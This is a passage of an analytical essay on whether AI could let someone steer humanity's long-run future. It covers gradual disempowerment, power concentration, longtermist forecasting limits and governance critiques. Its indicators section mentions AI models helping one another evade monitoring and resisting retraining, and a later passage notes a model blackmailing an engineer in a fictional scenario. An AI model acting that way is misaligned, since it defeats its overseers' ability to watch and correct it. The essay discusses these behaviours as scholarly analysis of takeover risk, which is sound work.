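Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for early signs of disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, and for ones in which users left the AI to make moral judgements or to make personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Some users asked Claude what to say in their romantic relationships and apparently sent its answers word for word. Those answers sometimes included instructions on how many hours to wait. Other users addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

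Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But chatbots have so many users that even a low rate affects many people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 800,000 such conversations a week.

Two findings suggest that the problem might not correct itself. Users gave these conversations a higher share of positive ratings than usual, so a company that trained its models on user ratings could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started sending ratings, or people may have come to trust AI more.

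The study measures what individuals do in single conversations. How much someone relies on a chatbot in his personal life doesn't determine whether he can go on strike or whether AI will take his job. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI are a possible link between individual reliance and a wider loss of human influence. If such teams reflect their human members' values less faithfully but still outcompete people who work alone, important work might drift away from human values before AI has replaced anyone. They haven't shown that this is happening.

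### Would people let it happen?

The sharpest criticism of gradual disempowerment comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. On this view, they include only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out those that would slow the process down, in which people notice what is happening to them, blame somebody and organise.

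A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that people lose one unit of influence in the economy, and that the effects on culture and the state come back round as a further loss of g units. If this repeats, the total loss is

$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}\qquad\text{for } 0\le g<1$$

If each loss of influence causes a further loss g times as large, a g of 0.8 makes the total loss five times the original. If resistance halves g to 0.4, the total is only about 1.7 times the original. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that raise g, and Jedlička describes forces that lower it, but neither paper measures it.

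Jedlička's historical examples show that people do resist, but they give less reason to think resistance works. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to resist, because many are highly skilled professionals who know how to organise. Writers in the American film industry have already gone on strike over AI.

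Strikes work because employers need the strikers, though, and under gradual disempowerment employers would no longer need them, so resistance would have to come early. This makes Jedlička's main idea more important than his examples. He uses "social singularity" for a social upheaval that people cause because they *expect* AI to transform society. It might come years before the technology could do so, while workers and voters still had something to bargain with, so enough fear of disempowerment could prevent it.

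Jedlička also doubts that events would go the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers better, while the Communist Party tightly controls how China uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a country that held back would fall behind and eventually have to follow. Jedlička doesn't claim to predict the result. He says suppressing a revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that society might develop just as Kulveit and colleagues expect for a long time before unrest breaks out.

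Others think somebody would stay in charge, because shareholders, directors and politicians all want to keep their power and can use AI systems to protect it if those systems obey them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, estimates that catastrophe through gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as catastrophe through extreme power concentration or misalignment, though this figure, like the 23%, is a guess.

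It also challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI must be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could do better, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. The result would depend heavily on whom the AI was aligned to. A country whose government was run by AI systems loyal to the president personally would become a dictatorship. If the systems were loyal to the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. That could still be a good arrangement, but people would find it hard to reverse if it went wrong.

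Much of this disagreement depends on how much competition there would be. A shareholder who can give any order, but will lose her company if she gives the wrong one, has authority but very little freedom. If one company or state had no serious rivals, its leaders could steer the future as they liked. If there were many evenly matched rivals, people could own and command all the AI in the world and still be unable to choose the future it led to.

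Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, described an intermediate case in an interview for 80,000 Hours. American elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody believes. In this scenario, most people, though not all, have lost control without a coup.

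### What keeps power spread out

Power is still widely spread in some respects. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. No leading AI company is far ahead of the others, and their governments can restrain them. States with nuclear weapons could threaten a rival that seemed about to dominate them.

Would-be autocrats also fail more often than people expect. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, a May 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, points to the election defeat of Hungary's Viktor Orbán the month before and argues that it is not uncommon for such leaders to lose elections. An autocrat who still has to win elections may be voted out before he can finish automating the state with AI.

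Slow adoption would help for the same reason. Cautious generals, strict regulators and strong unions all give people more time to notice a danger and react to it. But delay doesn't protect a country whose rivals adopt faster, and it does little against a company that uses its best AI only internally.

Existing checks on power would also need to act quickly enough, since a court that takes months to hear a case can't do much about a takeover that lasts a week. Hadshar said in an interview with Qureshi that people can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. She is hopeful about AI tools that help people understand what is going on, and about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

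The case for dispersed power is strong as a description of the present but weaker as a forecast, because it relies partly on others still needing voters, workers and soldiers, and that need may not last. Dispersed power is also only limited comfort, because the rivalry that may stop any one power from steering the future also drives gradual disempowerment.

### Telling the answers apart

Replacing an army's soldiers with drones could be a step towards a dictatorship, an AI takeover or a state that nobody really runs. What happens when somebody tries to stop or reverse a decision shows more clearly who holds control.

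- Rule by a few people would look more likely if military AI followed a leader's order after a court had ruled it illegal, if auditors found secret loyalties, or if one company's internal models pulled far ahead of anything others could use.
- AI takeover would look more likely if models from different developers helped one another evade monitoring outside tests, or kept resisting attempts to retrain them.
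- Gradual disempowerment would look more likely if AI systems obeyed every order, but owners, ministers and voters who all wanted to reverse a change found that they couldn't afford to.
- Continued dispersal would look more likely if leading companies kept losing their lead within months, and if courts, elections and strikes still forced the owners of AI to change course.

Strikes that no longer disrupt anything may be the earliest warning that people are losing control. Such a strike shows at once that the strikers have lost their leverage, whereas governments can go on holding elections long after the results have stopped mattering.

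## Can anyone foresee whether such influence would do good?

Someone who gained lasting control over civilisation would still need foresight, the third condition, to steer it towards a good outcome. The philosopher G. E. Moore doubted such foresight in 1903, writing that nobody who weighed consequences rationally would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries. Philosophers now discuss the problem mostly in connection with longtermism. If nobody can predict how an action will affect the distant future, the size of that future is no reason to choose one action over another.

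### Three limits

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how often a person's best option is one whose expected long-run benefits outweigh the expected short-run effects of every available option. He thinks this is rare, because most decisions face at least one of three limits.

The first is that, although an action might change the far future enormously, the probability of an effect usually falls much faster than its size rises. Thorstad illustrates this with a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation is the value of saving ten lives. The chance of doing more than fifty lives' worth of good is then less than one in a million, and effects on billions of people are so improbable that they add practically nothing to the expected value. He doesn't claim that every action follows a bell curve. If the probabilities fell more slowly than the effects grew,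 the rare, enormous effects would account for most of the expected value.

The second limit is that unpredictable effects can wash out. A careless driver might run over the future founder of a world government or that founder's chief opponent. She can't tell which is more likely, so the two possibilities roughly cancel in the expected value of her driving. Even hindsight may not show whether an influence did good. Rome's sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but more than two thousand years later it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better.

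Thorstad borrows a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson to show how little a weak forecast should change anyone's mind. Start by assuming that an action is as likely to do good as harm. Somebody then forecasts that it will do an amount of good s, but forecasts contain errors. The best estimate of the good it will do is now D × s, where

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}$$

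Here σ_U is the typical size of an action's true long-run value, and σ_ε is the typical size of a forecasting error. If the typical error is ten times the typical true value, D is 1/101, and a forecast of 1,000 units of good should raise the estimate from zero to about ten.

He has several reasons for thinking that the errors are large. Researchers have checked some forecasts that looked 20 or 30 years ahead and found mixed accuracy, but he knows of no such studies covering centuries, outside a few narrow areas of science. Very few economists or risk analysts will make predictions that far ahead. Value is also harder to predict than any single quantity. One can estimate how many malaria deaths a supply of bed nets will prevent, but the value of the nets also depends on how they affect population size, economic growth and government services.

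The third limit is that people don't notice their best options. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on exactly the right days, may greatly improve the course of history. But a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children, so she chooses among half a dozen well-known charities. Probably none of these has long-run effects large and predictable enough to outweigh the good of preventing blindness now.

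### Asteroids and AI

Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions. In the 1990s the US Congress began funding the Space Guard Survey, which found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. An asteroid that size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and he cites estimates of the expected number of future people that range from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵.

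On the lowest estimate, detecting a century's asteroids would save

$$10^{13}\times\frac{1}{6{,}000}\times 10^{-6}\approx 1{,}700\ \text{lives}$$

in expectation, at about $42,000 each. Thorstad reports a cost of $7, but his inputs give that answer only if one leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. The correction matters, because the best present-day charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. The survey would beat them only if the future held at least ten times as many people as the lowest estimate. Since the other estimates go so much higher, his conclusion probably survives.

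The three limits have little force here. Extinction can last a very long time, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress already knew what it could do about the problem. In an earlier talk, Thorstad said that a philanthropist free to support any cause could do far worse than choose a longtermist one.

He is more doubtful about attempts to reduce the risks from AI, which are harder to forecast than those from asteroids. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. They may instead have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems, and in late 2023 they lost their seats on its board. Longtermists also lobbied for limits on exports of American computer chips to China, which may have worsened relations between the two countries. People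 still disagree about whether these efforts have done good or harm, even over just a few years.

### Do the effects of past events last?

Thorstad's claim that effects fade relies partly on persistence studies, in which economists compare a past feature of a place with conditions there today. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the hardest-hit and least-hit areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

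Other studies found effects lasting centuries. Regions of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade seem to have less social trust today, and societies that adopted the plough early seem to divide work more sharply between men and women. In *Persistence*, a survey of this research, Voth (2020) reports that differences in national income in 1500 still explain about 20% of the variation in 1998. But the relative wealth of some places has changed dramatically. The Caribbean sugar islands were once among the richest places in the world, while South Korea was poor two generations ago and is now rich.

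Voth concludes that persistence is real. The main statistical objection is that neighbouring places resemble one another. Suppose northern Italian towns are richer than southern ones and also, by coincidence, had more of some medieval custom. A researcher who counts two hundred towns as two hundred independent pieces of evidence will find a strong link between the custom and wealth, even though the towns provide little more than a single comparison between north and south.

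Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics, each of which tended to be similar in nearby towns. A standard test should have found a false link in about 5% of the simulations, but it found one in 38%. They then corrected for this problem in one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Most of the studies had reported odds of at least a thousand to one against getting such a result by chance, but after the correction only two of the 30 results met the usual 5% standard. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, had already applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

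Conley and Kelly emphasise that they haven't disproved persistence, and that the available data can't show whether the distant past matters enormously or hardly at all. The same caution applies to Thorstad's examples, since failing to detect an effect of bombing doesn't prove there was none. *Persistence* (2023), Jaime Sevilla's review for MacAskill's 2022 book, re-analysed seven studies and found "moderate evidence" of long-term effects passed from parents to children.

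Nobody disputes that some effects last, including the physical effects of carbon dioxide. But even a well-established case of cultural persistence would do little to show that people can steer the long-run future. The first farmers to use a plough affected how men and women divided their work centuries later, but they neither intended nor foresaw this.

### How long would a benefit last?

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a way to calculate what a fading effect is worth. Suppose somebody manages to put the world in a better state, for instance by founding a good institution. The benefit ends when some later event cancels it. A war might destroy the institution, or other people might have founded the same one anyway. If cancelling events arrive at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). A benefit worth v a year is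 then worth, in expectation,

$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{v}{r}$$

Tarsney multiplies this by the chance that the attempt succeeds and stops counting when the universe or the solar system can no longer support life. An effect with an r of 0.001 lasts 1,000 years on average, and one with an r of 0.000001 lasts a million years.

Nobody knows what r is, and this uncertainty greatly increases the expected value. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 0.001 and a 1% chance that it is 0.000001. The expected duration is

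$$0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990\ \text{years}$$

About 91% of this total comes from the case that has only a 1% chance of being true. Averaging the two rates before calculating the duration would give about 1,010 years, less than a tenth of the right answer.

An effect's survival is also evidence about r. If this one lasted 10,000 years, the chance that it was the durable kind would rise from 1% to about 99.5%.

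Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, including only a 2-in-100-trillion chance that the money prevents extinction. If humanity never leaves the solar system, preventing extinction is the better choice only if events that would cancel the benefit happen less often than about once in 80 million years. If civilisation spreads to other stars, there is much more to lose, so preventing extinction is the better choice even if such events happen once in 7,400 years.

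These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the chance of success were one in ten billion, and civilisation in the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as it does now, the first threshold would be about once in 170 years.

Once Tarsney allows for uncertainty, optimistic possibilities largely determine the result. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilisation spreads through space, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is a millionth or less, makes preventing extinction at least 47 times as valuable as public health. He is uneasy because the whole advantage could depend on possibilities whose combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people think it is fanatical to base decisions on such tiny chances, though philosophers haven't agreed on a better rule.

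### Good or bad?

So far the calculation has assumed that the effect is good. If it is good with probability q, and otherwise just as bad, its expected value is

$$(2q-1)\times\frac{v}{r}$$

If the influence has a 50.1% chance of doing good and a 49.9% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is only 0.2% of the effect's size. The 10,990 years in the example are then worth about 22 years of certain benefit.

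Twenty-two years of benefit to the whole world would still be worth a great deal. If we were sure that r was one in a million, the same slight advantage would be worth 2,000 years. A longtermist can therefore accept that the future is very hard to predict and still think small improvements in the odds are worth pursuing.

Tarsney considers a similar worry, that a civilisation might survive for a very long time but shift between good and bad conditions, so that ensuring its survival would have almost no expected value. He thinks this deserves investigation but doubts that the good and the bad would cancel out almost exactly, since that would be an improbable coincidence.

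However, in Thorstad's argument the odds are nearly even because we begin by knowing nothing and then learn very little, not because of a coincidence in the world. It is also hard to believe that anyone can estimate the odds to a tenth of a percentage point. A forecaster who says 50.1% could as easily have said 49.9%, which would have reversed the recommendation.

The forecaster's odds of being right may also be worse for the longest-lasting effects, which matter most. Suppose an effect has a 99% chance of lasting about a thousand years and a 1% chance of lasting a million. She is 90% sure that it would be good in the shorter case, but has no idea whether it would be good in the longer one. If any harm would be as large as the benefit, the shorter case contributes the equivalent of about 790 years of certain benefit. The longer case contributes nothing, although it accounts for 91% of the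 expected duration.

### Would AGI make the effects more predictable?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide, because AGI could remove the usual reasons that influence fades, such as foreign conquest and the deaths of rulers. In Tarsney's terms, r would then be much smaller for some effects than it has ever been.

If AGI fixed some feature of the world directly, it might also be easier to tell whether the effect would stay good or bad. A regime that tortured its subjects and never changed would be as bad in its millionth year as in its first. By contrast, any influence the driver has on world government passes through a long chain of other people's decisions.

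Critics answer that MacAskill shows some effects could easily have gone otherwise and would last, but doesn't show that anyone can predict whether they would be good. If rulers stopped dying, for example, they might hold back moral progress, or they might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than any mortal. A treaty on outer space could prevent a destructive scramble for territory, but it could also block a better one written later with the help of superintelligence. Making the future less open doesn't by itself make it better. If two outcomes worth 0 and 100 are equally likely, locking one in at random leaves the expected value at 50.

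The criticism is fair for most of MacAskill's examples, but he gives reasons to expect harm from a global dictatorship. People who seize that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator needn't listen to anyone who disagrees with him, and people with different moral views would lose the chance to make bargains that benefit them all. These reasons seem strong enough to put the odds of a bad outcome well above 50.1%. MacAskill says much less about whether a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China. He argues mainly that the difference could matter for a very long time.

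### Is extinction a special case?

Some people who doubt that we can improve the far future make an exception for preventing extinction. They say we only have to believe that a future with civilisation would be better than an empty one to think this worthwhile. MacAskill disagrees, because another civilisation might take our place if we went extinct.

If we take his estimates as a 50% chance that another species would replace us and, if none did, a 50% chance that aliens would, the chance that neither would is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would on average be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth only about a quarter of what people usually assume.

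This figure is rough and could be too low, partly because it leaves out the wait for a new civilisation. If humans would otherwise have flourished on Earth for another billion years, and the next intelligent species took 300 million years to appear, even a perfect replacement would miss 30% of that time. The delay would matter much less to a civilisation that spread through space and lasted for trillions of years. Extinction would also be worse if the newcomers achieved less value than we would. If they achieved half as much, the expected loss would be 25% plus half of 75%, or 62.5%. If they achieved more than we would, the loss would be less than 25%, and our extinction could improve the long-run future.

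MacAskill's argument works better for AI takeover. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover bad in the long run has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare one human future with another. Human futures may resemble each other more than they resemble an AI's, but he thinks they could still differ dramatically in value.

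Uncertainty about good and bad therefore affects the case for preventing extinction too, but it may affect it less than the case for steering. Suppose we are sure that a human future would be good, and compare preventing extinction with an attempt to steer whose effects would be equally large and lasting. Even after we cut the weight of preventing extinction by three-quarters, the attempt to steer would need at least a 62.5% chance of doing good rather than harm to match it. Preventing a cruel dictatorship might meet that standard, but most political reforms probably wouldn't. If we aren't sure that a human future would be good, we have to reduce the value of preventing extinction as well.

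Tarsney also favours preventing extinction over reforming institutions or values because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. This probably makes r, the rate at which later events cancel an intervention's effects, higher for reforms. But founders would set up an AGI-enforced constitution so that later generations could not undo it. If the enforcement worked, this advantage of preventing extinction could largely disappear.

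### What AGI could help anyone foresee

AGI might help people notice options they would otherwise miss. Tarsney imagines a person with ordinary human abilities who knows the exact chance of every outcome of every action. She could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. He concludes that our main limitation is lack of knowledge, since she would have enormous influence over the far future without any unusual power. A superintelligent adviser would know far less than she would, but it could compare many more plans than any human government.

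An artificial general intelligence would still have trouble forecasting systems in which small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast of world politics doubles every ten years. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely would then extend the useful forecast by only about a century, and measuring it a million times more precisely would extend it by about two. People would also have to wait 500 years to find out how good the system's 500-year forecasts were, even if it predicted elections brilliantly five years ahead.

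A dominant institution could avoid some of these difficulties by controlling events instead of predicting them. A ruler doesn't have to forecast whether a law will survive if his AI systems can stop anyone from repealing it, but he would still have to know whether the law was good. The founders of a civilisation devoted to pleasure might correctly predict that it would keep producing pleasure for a million years, but wrongly believe that pleasure was all that mattered.

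If there are moral truths that careful thinking can uncover, AGI might help find them. But faster thinking and more data don't guarantee that it would, and people who disagreed with its conclusions might have no independent way to tell whether it was right.

The expected harm from such mistakes would be greater if r were lower. If r were one in a million and the odds were really 49.9 to 50.1, a slight advantage that seemed to be worth 2,000 years of benefit would actually be an expected loss of the same size.

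## Do governance critics show that such steering is implausible or illegitimate?

Philosophers who doubt our foresight often grant, if only for the sake of argument, that AI could give somebody lasting control. Many people who study how societies govern technology don't. Some of them think such steering is implausible because they don't expect AI to give anyone so much power, which is an objection to the second condition, control. Others object on the fourth condition, authority. They think such steering is illegitimate because nobody has the right to settle humanity's course, even if they could.

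The same critics often argue that using AI to steer humanity's future is both implausible and illegitimate. These charges are in tension, because if AI could never steer the future, it would hardly matter who had the right to steer with it. A critic who underestimates AI may still be right that its makers lack authority, and the complaint would then be more urgent than the critic realises.

### Is AGI a myth?

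Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) that AGI is an illusion that distorts how governments regulate digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* had already summarised his argument in May 2024, listing three connected fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence like ours, that it would have humanlike goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation would give it power over us.

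The arguments about lock-in require only that machines behave intelligently. A machine could replace a dictator's soldiers whether or not it understood anything. These arguments are therefore compatible with the objection in Salvaggio (2026), *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, which disputes a commentary in Nature that declared AGI already here. Salvaggio traces the commentary's mistake to the theory that intelligent behaviour is all there is to intelligence.

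AGI does require breadth, but recent evidence on breadth weakens Mueller's case. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. This sixteenfold rise in about a year makes it hard to call AGI a myth, although a system that fails on more than half of such projects isn't AGI.

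The warning against assuming that AI systems have humanlike goals is useful, because a model that blackmails an engineer in a fictional scenario may be continuing a familiar kind of story without any wish to survive. But a system that imitated power-seeking reliably enough could do as much damage as one that wanted power. The warning also doesn't apply to coups by people.

Mueller's argument about power is stronger. Clever people seldom rule the world, and a system in a data centre depends on others for its electricity and chips. But calculation can sometimes be a source of power. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding the methods. Somebody would still have to break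 into an important system to do harm with such a discovery. But people may also give machines power that the machines could not have taken, for instance by putting them in charge of weapons.

### A technology like electricity?

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI.

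The argument depends on separating several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a new method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave the eight years of testing.

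In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, added that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of delaying an upgrade.

The adoption figures for late 2026 fit this account well. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that a quarter of US businesses use AI. AI has become much more capable within a year or so, but McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed flat at 37%.

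However, slow adoption limits only some of the ways AI could determine the long-run future. A government could automate its army while most shops and hospitals carried on as before. Human control of AI would also offer little protection against a human dictator, since the dictator would be one of the people in control.

The essay also doesn't cover the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have predicted computers. If they are right, a lock-in could still happen in 2090, though people would have much more time to prevent it.

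They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, AGI would add little to a ruler's political foresight, and a ruler who hoped to rely on propaganda would need force or money instead. They also note that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, made forecasts in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. He is only one forecaster, but his record fits the suspicion that value is harder to predict than capability.

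Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their position on AI that improves itself. In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI did this. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the thesis "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think institutions will change more slowly than AI does. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

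METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That isn't a discontinuity, though an early stage of one might look much the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticize the idea of an AI-run institution more directly. In May 2026 they argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, that AGI doesn't offer the prospect of a bureaucracy without humans, and that the debate still follows the science fiction of the 1990s. An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, but the AI-run institution remains a conjecture.

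### What the experts thought in early 2025

Critics have often cited a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, 76% of the nearly 500 AI researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* asked why policymakers behaved as if they disagreed with the researchers.

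The survey is out of date because the researchers answered it before the systems of 2026 existed. The 76% figure was about one method of reaching AGI, so it is not evidence that they thought AGI was impossible.

Experts still disagree, but some now argue about whether AGI will take a couple of years or a couple of decades. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and puts his median date for full automation at 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion at over 50%. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence could be able to overthrow the government within a year. A podcast host chooses guests with something striking to say, so these numbers can't replace a survey. They do show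 that Erdil, usually cast as the sceptic, now takes the possibility seriously.

### Who gains from talk of AGI?

Another criticism is that talk of AGI benefits the companies building it. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Companies can use it to attract investment and excuse almost any cost, and governments can use it to put off dealing with the AI they already have. The institute notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a definition that suits investors but has little to do with intelligence. It also notes that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a similarly ambitious AI programme that failed.

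Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but find three faults in how longtermists discuss them. Longtermists treat AGI as inevitable when people could choose to promote or avoid it. They put precise numbers on guesses, as if the chance of an AI catastrophe could be known like the odds of a coin toss. They also make a contested moral view look neutral by relying on calculations, which can easily include trillions of future lives but have no good way to include dignity or justice.

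They add that risks with a short, simple explanation may get more attention than risks with a long one. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weak democracy might fail to coordinate, which might leave it unable to deal with a catastrophe. They think this route to civilisational collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it.

The complaint about precision is sound. It applies to the 23% estimate for extreme concentration of power, and to MacAskill's estimate that a third of the uncertainty about the future's value will disappear this century. The complaint about inevitability is weaker, because someone can describe what would follow if people built AGI without believing that AGI is inevitable. Critics who reject inevitability also believe in a kind of steering. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) want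 researchers to turn AI towards helping workers and away from replacing them, an effort that would be pointless if nobody could influence the technology's direction.

People who warn about AGI may have a commercial interest in doing so, but we can't judge from that whether they are right. The more important question is whether attention to AGI displaces attention to present harms, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged delusions and assisted suicide. In December a European ban on AI "nudification" apps came into force. But the law that introduced the ban also delayed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is a serious setback for people whom such systems already affect, though we can't conclude that worries about AGI caused it.

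Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, also warns that if people accept that a technology is too dangerous to expose to democratic pressure, they will leave it to a select few, who can then use fear of it to protect their own position. This worry is more serious if AGI is possible, because the few would control something much more powerful.

### By what right?

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, written soon after MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* appeared, Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill never explains what entitles him and his allies to act as "the philosophical legislators of much of the future". Neither the living nor the unborn have consented. In his next post, Schliesser observes that conquerors brought about most of the lasting lock-ins that MacAskill himself describes, which ought to make anyone wary of attempting another.

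MacAskill might reply that he wants the opposite of conquest. He would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if it is going to happen anyway, he would like open-minded and exploratory values to win. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes the passage where MacAskill says this and calls its intentions good. But he objects that respecting deep moral disagreement also means tolerating people who are closed-minded or don't want to explore new moralities. He also argues that people have a strong interest in not having to take part in projects they find repugnant, and that ignoring this interest makes them indignant and sooner or later leads them to resist.

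Taken literally, the charge is too strong. Schliesser accepts that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal, and nobody needs permission to write a book about which values should guide the future. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker whose campaign against slavery MacAskill admires, had no mandate either.

The charge of illegitimacy gets stronger as other people lose the ability to refuse. Müller and Spielkamp describe how a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, placed someone in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is influence, but voters can remove a senator. They can't remove a company that writes the values of an AI system used by millions, although customers can switch to another system. Under an AGI-enforced constitution, people would have neither option.

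Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small group with unusual beliefs dominates the study of existential risk. Many of its members think that humanity should realise as much value as possible, largely through advanced technology, and this affects which dangers they study and what they would give up to avoid them. Most people don't share these beliefs, yet everyone would have to live with policies based on them. Cremer and Kemp want the field to include a wider range of views and to make more of its choices democratically. This wouldn't guarantee good decisions, since a majority can be short-sighted. But people who want others to give up a great deal today for a very distant benefit should at least have to persuade them.

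In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about AI companies. O'Sullivan argues that executives warn that AGI could destroy humanity and that someone will certainly build it, so they can present themselves as its reluctant guardians. Once people accept this, a public debate about whether to build it seems like a luxury. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technology without people's consent.

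O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's board, which tried to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. The board had formal authority over the company but could not use it against the company's funders and employees.

O'Sullivan suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI, giving workers a say in the systems that manage them, and putting some computing power in public hands. People can decide whether the police should use a neural network to predict crime without understanding how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. That seems right for most uses of AI. It is harder to see how an assembly in one country could decide whether the world should have superintelligence, so he also proposes international agreements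 to limit the most dangerous research.

### Speaking for people who can't vote

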